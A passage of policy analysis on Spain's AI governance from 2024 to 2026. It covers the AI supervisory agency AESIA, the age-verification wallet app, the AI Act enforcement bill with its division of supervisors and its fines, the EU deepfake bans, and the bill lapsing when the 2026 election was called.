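AESIA had formally existed since August 2023 but had no director. Ledo opened the selection in April 2024 and chose from 106 applicants with advice from a committee of experts. On 12 June the governing council appointed Ignasi Belda, whose first task was to recruit staff. Belda, a computer engineer with doctorates in AI and technology law, had directed the Barcelona Science Park and founded a company that was developing a device to detect colorectal polyps (Ministry for Digital Transformation's *The Governing Council of AESIA appoints Ignasi Belda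 as Director-General* (2024)).

A week later Escrivá went to A Coruña to present the agency and sign the agreement for its headquarters, La Terraza. His slides, La Moncloa's *AESIA* (2024), gave it an ambitious list of tasks. It would supervise high-risk systems, such as those that select employees or assess borrowers, and coordinate the other Spanish authorities enforcing the AI Act. It would also represent Spain on the European AI Board, run the sandbox, evaluate ALIA, and act as a "think and do tank" that informed the public and led the debate on how far machines should make decisions.

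AESIA had almost no employees and had to choose between being a regulator and being a think tank, although combining the two makes some sense because inspectors need to know where the technology is going. The AI Act's first bans were due to apply within months. Escrivá said that AESIA would start operating in La Terraza "in the coming weeks" and that 2025 and 2026 would be very busy. In the same press coverage, collected in the Universidade da Coruña's *Dossier prensa escrita e dixital CEDI* (2024), reporters noted that the building needed work and that staff of the public broadcaster RTVE would first have to move out.

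Employees began working on site only in February 2025. They used one floor of the Casa de Veeduría while builders refurbished La Terraza (Casadomo (2025)). The council accepted Belda's resignation in December 2025, as BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026) records, and Alberto Gago took over in January.

### Age checks for adult websites

The ministry's best-known product that year was Cartera Digital Beta, a phone app meant to keep minors off pornographic websites. It came from a working group that the cabinet set up in March 2024. Escrivá's ministry chaired the group, and the youth and interior ministries, the data protection agency and the competition authority took part (Ministry for Digital Transformation's *El Gobierno constituye el Grupo de Trabajo* (2024)). Escrivá presented the app on 1 July. He said that children first saw pornography between the ages of 9 and 11,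 and that almost three in four minors watched it regularly (Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Digital Beta Wallet, the application that includes the age verification system* (2024)).

Users would prove their age once, with an electronic identity card or another official digital identity, and the app would then store credentials confirming that they were adults. A website would check the credential without learning the person's name. The app would issue credentials in batches of 30, which would expire after 30 days, and users who ran out could ask for more. Nobody could use a credential more than three times on the same platform. El Cronista explains that the limits were meant to stop anyone from tracing a user from site to site.

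The press called the app the *pajaporte*, from a slang word for masturbation and the word for passport. heise online's *Spain's "porn passport" to implement EU plans* mentions a more serious objection, the fear of data leaks. The design partly addressed this concern because websites received no names. But whoever issued the credentials still had to identify the applicant, so users had to trust that nobody would ever combine the two sets of records.

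The more serious objection was that the app would not work. Only adult platforms established in Spain had to check ages, and Escrivá could only invite the others to join. In *Puertas, campos y “pajaportes”*, Dans (2024) called the project a waste of public money, said its promoters had known from the start that it was useless, and told readers to distrust any attempt to solve such a problem country by country. Escrivá justified acting ahead of the EU's digital identity system, and asking platforms to do the same, by saying that "what is at stake requires it" (heise online).

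Dans was right about the limits of a national scheme. In June 2025 the Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) itself called for a common European tool, arguing that separate national ones were less effective against the big platforms. But he was too quick to call the work useless. A month earlier the European Commission had chosen the Spanish wallet as a pilot for its own age-checking app, according to Biometric Update's *Spain’s digital wallet to be included in EU age assurance app pilot*.

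### The move to the Bank of Spain

Pablo Hernández de Cos finished his term as governor of the Bank of Spain in June 2024. The prime minister proposes each governor for a single six-year term, and the economy minister has to present the candidate to a committee of Congress, which does not vote. On 4 September Cuerpo told the committee that the government had chosen Escrivá.

The conservative People's Party (PP), the main opposition, objected that a minister could not go straight from the cabinet to running an independent institution. By custom, the government chose the governor and the opposition suggested the deputy. The PP refused to suggest a deputy for Escrivá, and the government appointed Soledad Núñez, who had run the treasury under an earlier Socialist government.

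Cuerpo defended the choice on merit. Few Spaniards had Escrivá's experience of central banking, and the law did not bar ministers. The government could also note that Luis de Guindos went straight from Rajoy's economy ministry to the vice-presidency of the European Central Bank in 2018, and that Escrivá had first taken charge of AIReF under a PP government.

The main issue was Escrivá's independence rather than his competence. The European Central Bank sets interest rates, so Sánchez could gain little influence over them by placing an ally at the Bank of Spain. But the governor does control the bank's analysis of the Spanish economy, including public debt and the pension reform that Escrivá himself had written. The comparison with de Guindos is weak on this point because he went to the ECB, which is responsible for the whole euro area. The PP had the better argument about the appearance of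 independence, and a year or two outside government would have largely met it.

Óscar López, until then Sánchez's chief of staff, took over from Escrivá in September, becoming the third minister in charge of digital policy in less than a year, counting Calviño. Ledo also left, after eight months, and María González Veracruz moved from the telecommunications secretariat to replace her. The strategy stayed in force, and the new team inherited most of its deadlines. One was for a cybersecurity law, which the government had promised by the end of 2024 but did not deliver in time. In November, nine months after Escrivá's reorganisation, the cabinet reorganised SEDIA again (ESMARTCITY (2024)).

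## López, the AI bill and the 2026 election

López, a political scientist, had been Sánchez's chief of staff since 2021. He had served as the Socialist party's organisation secretary and run Paradores, the state hotel chain. Unlike Calviño and Escrivá, who came to digital policy from economics, he came from the party.

So did his two secretaries of state, whom the cabinet appointed on 24 September 2024. González Veracruz, the new head of SEDIA, had a degree in biochemistry and held a post as a secondary-school physics and chemistry teacher. She had sat in the Murcia regional parliament, in Congress and on three of the party's federal executives, where her responsibilities included science, innovation and new technologies. Antonio Hernando, a lawyer and former Socialist spokesman in Congress, took over telecommunications. He had been López's deputy in the prime minister's office, according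 to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *María González Veracruz and Antonio Hernando, new Secretaries of State* (2024).

One reasonable objection is that González Veracruz, a politician who owes her career to the party, has less reason than an outsider to tell the prime minister that one of his projects is failing. This matters because SEDIA awards grants, writes technical guides for companies and presides over the AI supervisor, AESIA. But secretary of state is a political post. Spanish law reserves most directorates-general, one level down, for senior civil servants, and lets the government choose secretaries of state freely. González Veracruz also had scientific training, which her predecessor Ledo did not, and already knew the ministry. Her appointment is easier to defend than the concentration of party figures at the top, where nobody had Artigas's experience of running a technology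 company.

While minister, López became leader of the Socialists in Madrid in early 2025 and later their candidate for the region's presidency. In September 2026 he said he would keep both the ministry and the candidacy for as long as Sánchez saw fit (The Objective, *López compaginará ministerio y candidatura a Madrid «hasta que lo considere» Sánchez*, 2026). In the same remarks he claimed that Madrid had never received more investment than under the current central government.

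López defended holding three posts in an interview on public television by comparing himself with Isabel Díaz Ayuso, the conservative president of the Madrid region (González-Madiedo, 2026, *Óscar López justifica en TVE su triple cargo comparándose con Ayuso*). Ayuso leads the regional government and her party in the same region, whereas López was running a national ministry while preparing to stand for regional office.

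### The AI governance bill

López's main legislative task was a law to apply the EU AI Act in Spain. The Act binds companies directly, but each member state had to name its own supervisors and set its own penalties by 2 August 2025. The cabinet approved a first draft on 11 March 2025 but did not approve the final bill until 26 May 2026. Congress sent the text to its economy committee on 8 June and published it on 12 June, with amendments due by the end of the month.

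The bill, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), has 41 articles, most of which needed only an ordinary majority. Three parts had the rank of organic law, so they needed an absolute majority in Congress, which Sánchez's coalition did not have on its own. These were the offences for police use of live biometric identification, an offence for searching recorded footage without asking for authorisation, and a change to the electoral law.

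The government divided supervision among existing bodies according to their expertise:

| Authority | What it would supervise |
|---|---|
| AESIA | Bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, and reading emotions at work or school; high-risk systems in infrastructure, education, employment and most essential services; labelling of AI content |
| Data protection agency (AEPD) and its regional counterparts | Bans on indiscriminate collection of facial images and on sorting people by sensitive biometric traits; migration, asylum and border systems |
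| General Council of the Judiciary | Bans on predicting crime from a person's profile and on live biometric identification by police; high-risk systems in policing and the courts |
| Bank of Spain | Credit scoring by the institutions it supervises |
| Securities regulator (CNMV) | Credit scoring by the firms it supervises |
| Directorate-General for Insurance | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
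| Existing product-safety authorities | AI in toys, machinery, medical devices and similar goods |

One result is that Escrivá, as governor of the Bank of Spain, would have regained a small part in AI policy.

AESIA was to cover anything the other supervisors did not, and to step in for any product-safety authority that reported lacking staff, money or technical means. It would also receive complaints from the public and pass them to the right supervisor within ten working days. Anyone could complain, including a rejected job applicant who suspected an algorithm was to blame, but complaining would not make them a party to the case.

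The strongest reason for dividing the work is that a bank supervisor already understands credit and has inspectors inside the banks. The AI Act also requires particular independence from whoever supervises AI in policing, borders, justice and elections, which AESIA lacked. But dividing the work makes supervision harder to coordinate. AESIA would chair a joint committee of supervisors, but its decisions would not bind the judiciary's council or the independent regulators.

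Having the judiciary's council supervise police systems is the least convincing choice. The council already oversees data protection in the courts, so it makes sense for it to supervise AI used by judges. But police use of facial recognition falls outside that role, and the AEPD has far more experience with biometric data. The AEPD would also have supervised biometric identification in other settings, so two authorities would have needed to understand much the same technology.

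The government also tried to address AESIA's dependence on the ministry. Within six months of the law taking effect, it would have had to start work on a new legal form for the agency, with full independence, a transparent procedure for appointing its directors, fixed grounds for dismissing them and a ban on outside instructions. The first draft had left oversight of AI in elections to the Central Electoral Board. The final bill gave it to AESIA, but only once the new legal form took effect. Ministers thus accepted that an agency under a secretary of state should not police election campaigns, though they were willing to let it supervise schools and employers in the meantime.

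### Fines and public bodies

The bill had four levels of fines. For companies, the limit was the fixed sum or the share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher:

- up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent for using or selling a banned system;
- up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent for failing to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system;
- up to 7.5 million euros or 1 per cent for serious offences, such as selling a high-risk system that does not meet the requirements, or publishing a deepfake without disclosing that it is artificial;
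- up to 500,000 euros or 0.5 per cent for minor offences, such as leaving the provider's contact details off a product.

Small firms could face the lower of the two figures. A company would pay a quarter less if it admitted responsibility, a quarter less if it paid early, and half as much if it did both. Supervisors could also order a company to withdraw or disconnect a banned system, or one that had caused a serious incident.

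The government chose lower maximum fines than the AI Act allows. The Act permits fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for most breaches of the rules on high-risk systems, but the bill put nearly all of these in the category for fines of up to 7.5 million euros or 1 per cent. The lower ceiling may make little difference to a Spanish start-up, but for a multinational the gap between 1 and 3 per cent could be hundreds of millions of euros.

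Public bodies would have faced no fines. A supervisor could declare that a public body had broken the law, issue a warning and order it to stop, and officials might face disciplinary proceedings. The AI Act lets each country choose this, and the exemption makes some sense because a fine on a ministry mostly moves public money from one account to another. But the bill contains a detailed list of offences for live biometric identification in law enforcement, and because the police are a public body, a force that scanned a crowd without authorisation would have faced a warning rather than a fine.

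Two further measures for the central administration went beyond the AI Act. The government added them after many people asked for similar measures in the public consultation, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026).

Every state body would have had to appoint an AI delegate, a permanent official or employee who knew both the technology and the rules. The delegate would have developed internal policy and advised on whether a system might discriminate or harm fundamental rights. The role resembles that of the data protection officers public bodies already have.

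The second measure was an inventory of AI systems used in electronic administrative procedures, including those that are not high-risk. The administration would record at least each system's supplier, the body using it and its category. Citizens would have learned from this that an algorithm was involved in a decision, but not how it worked.

The inventory left out defence, national security, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, as well as systems for detecting benefit fraud. Entries for tax-fraud systems could reveal nothing about how the systems selected people, and the bill amended the tax law to keep those systems confidential. The government reasonably argued that fraudsters could exploit a published selection method. However, an error by one of these systems can cause someone to lose a benefit or face a tax inspection, and an entry giving only a system's name and purpose would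 not have helped fraudsters much. Regional and local governments, which run most health care and schools, did not have to keep an inventory.

### What AESIA can fine without the law

Press accounts disagree about whether AESIA needed this bill to impose penalties. In September 2026, El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* reported that the agency had held full power since August 2025 to issue fines of up to 35 million euros.

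The AI Act's chapter on penalties did begin to apply in August 2025, and 35 million euros is its ceiling for banned practices. But the chapter requires member states to set the rules on penalties, and Spain had not done so. In the bill's preamble, the government explained that only a rule with the rank of law can define offences, grade the penalties and give an authority the power to impose them. The ministry made the same point in its press release, citing Spain's general law on the public sector. AESIA's 2023 statute mentions penalties, but it is a royal decree, which ranks too low to create them.

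The legal texts therefore indicate that, without a new law, AESIA cannot fine a company for breaking the AI Act. The Act's bans still bind companies, and the agency can still give advice and run tests with volunteers.

Some companies can face fines from other authorities. Under data protection law, the AEPD can fine companies up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of turnover when an AI system misuses personal data. Labour inspectors keep their powers over employers. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, so the Spanish bill left out offences involving them. The gap in enforcement is widest for systems that manipulate people or exploit their weaknesses without clearly breaking an older law.

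### López on regulation and innovation

López presented the bill at the press conference after the cabinet meeting of 26 May. He called Spain "the best example that regulation and innovation do not compete" and described it as a world leader in developing, adopting and regulating AI. He also called the debate about AI "civilisational", a choice between going forward and going back. He was more combative than Escrivá, who had wanted society to reach a broad consensus, but both thought the country should adopt AI quickly.

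His slides, La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), listed the evidence. A Stanford University index ranked Spain seventh in the world for AI progress. Spain had two of the EU's "AI factories" (supercomputing centres open to companies and researchers), the public language model ALIA, and more than 1.5 billion euros for deploying AI. It was also the first European country with an AI supervisory agency.

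Seventh place is respectable, though well short of world leadership. The list shows that Spain had both rules and AI projects, but it cannot show that the rules did no harm, because they had hardly begun to operate and no Spanish company had yet had to fear a fine from AESIA. The supercomputing centres and ALIA were also publicly funded and would exist under almost any regulation. López's claim may be right, but in 2026 it was too early to test it in Spain.

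The ministry presented the bill as a guarantee of human supervision in cases that could affect fundamental rights. The duty comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with suitable skills, training and authority. The Spanish bill would have made failure to do so a serious offence, and the government stressed in the preamble that it added no requirements to the European ones. The penalty was still worth having, because organisations can easily neglect a duty if there is no penalty for breaching it.

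### The deepfake bans

Spain had more success in Brussels. On 7 May 2026, in the Digital Omnibus talks, EU negotiators agreed to add two bans to the AI Act's original eight, one on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes and one on AI-made images of child abuse. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital described the additions as a Spanish initiative with French support. It linked the first ban to the scandal over nude images of women and minors that Grok, the assistant on the social network X, had produced.

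That is the government's own account, and the bans also needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the other member states. Still, the subject fits Spain's work elsewhere. Two months later, López raised the protection of children from deepfakes at the UN dialogue in Geneva.

The Spanish bill's clause on banned practices listed only the eight original bans as offences, although the cabinet approved the text nearly three weeks after the deal in Brussels. AESIA would have supervised the new bans by default, but nobody could have imposed fines for breaking them unless deputies amended the bill.

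### Promises to industry

Technology companies had other grievances. At a meeting in Santander in late summer 2026, López defended the government's record on AI. He treated it as settled that Spain would host an AI "gigafactory", the EU's name for its largest planned computing centres. El Español's *A Óscar López le "sobra ambición digital"* (2026) contrasts his confidence with the industry's pleas to be heard. By then the government was backing away from Sánchez's promise to bring a chip factory to Spain, and López did not explain exactly how it was using the European funds.

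The promise of a chip factory was always harder to keep than that of a supercomputer. A government can buy a supercomputer, but it can only offer subsidies to a chip manufacturer, which can choose among many countries. This difficulty is a better excuse for failing to attract a factory than for promising one. The complaint about the funds is more damaging, because the ministry was responsible for spending the European money and companies needed to know what they could apply for.

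Sánchez announced a new AI plan in September, meant to run for twelve months. A few weeks later he called an election.

### The election

On 5 October 2026 Sánchez brought the general election forward to 29 November, which ended the AI bill's progress through Congress. *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario* (Caballero, 2026) listed AI regulation the same day among the measures that parliament would no longer pass. Under the rules of Congress, almost all unfinished business lapses when parliament dissolves. Only proposals from regional parliaments and citizens' initiatives survived this time (Europa Press, *Herencia para el nuevo Congreso*, 2026), so the AI bill lapsed because it came from the government.

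The bill had been in Congress for about four months, much of that over the summer. The fourteen months between the first draft and the final text hurt its chances of passing more. If the cabinet had finished by the end of 2025, deputies would have had most of a year to pass it.

A Spanish cabinet keeps its full powers until polling day, so the government could still act by decree after dissolution. It issued a decree on data centres in November, in the last weeks before the vote.

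The PP won the election, and together with the far-right party Vox it has an absolute majority (Europa Press, *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría absoluta con Vox*, 2026). *PP y Vox ponen fin a la era de Sánchez* (Rodríguez, 2026) gave the two parties 186 of the 350 seats. A slightly earlier count in *Feijóo gana las elecciones del 29N* (Barrionuevo, 2026) had the PP on 132, the Socialists on 115 and Vox on 53. The PP, led by Alberto Núñez Feijóo, is well short of the 176 seats it needs for a majority of its own. *Claves del 29N* (Flores, Gutiérrez and Galán, 2026) attributes the right's return to dominance to Vox's advance.

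The defeat turned Sánchez's cabinet into a caretaker government, and López stays at the ministry until a new prime minister names a successor. He cannot revive the AI bill because the Government Act forbids a caretaker cabinet from sending bills to Congress. The next government can reuse his text, but it will have to approve it again and restart the parliamentary procedure.

It may do so without a digital ministry. In October a columnist wrote that everything suggested the ministry would soon disappear (El Español's *¿Réquiem por el Ministerio de Transformación Digital?* (2026)). Two weeks before the vote, El Español's *La élite europea en política digital* (2026) described the choice facing the winner and noted that only six of Europe's 16 most influential countries had such a ministry.

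That count shows that a separate ministry is not necessary, but it is little evidence of which arrangement works better. Spain did not get the full benefit of a separate minister, because López divided his time between AI, the civil service and a regional campaign, much as Calviño had divided hers between digital policy and the economy.

Feijóo could close the ministry by royal decree as soon as he took office. He would still have to put another minister in charge of SEDIA, and Spain would still have to pass an EU-required law on penalties that was due in August 2025.
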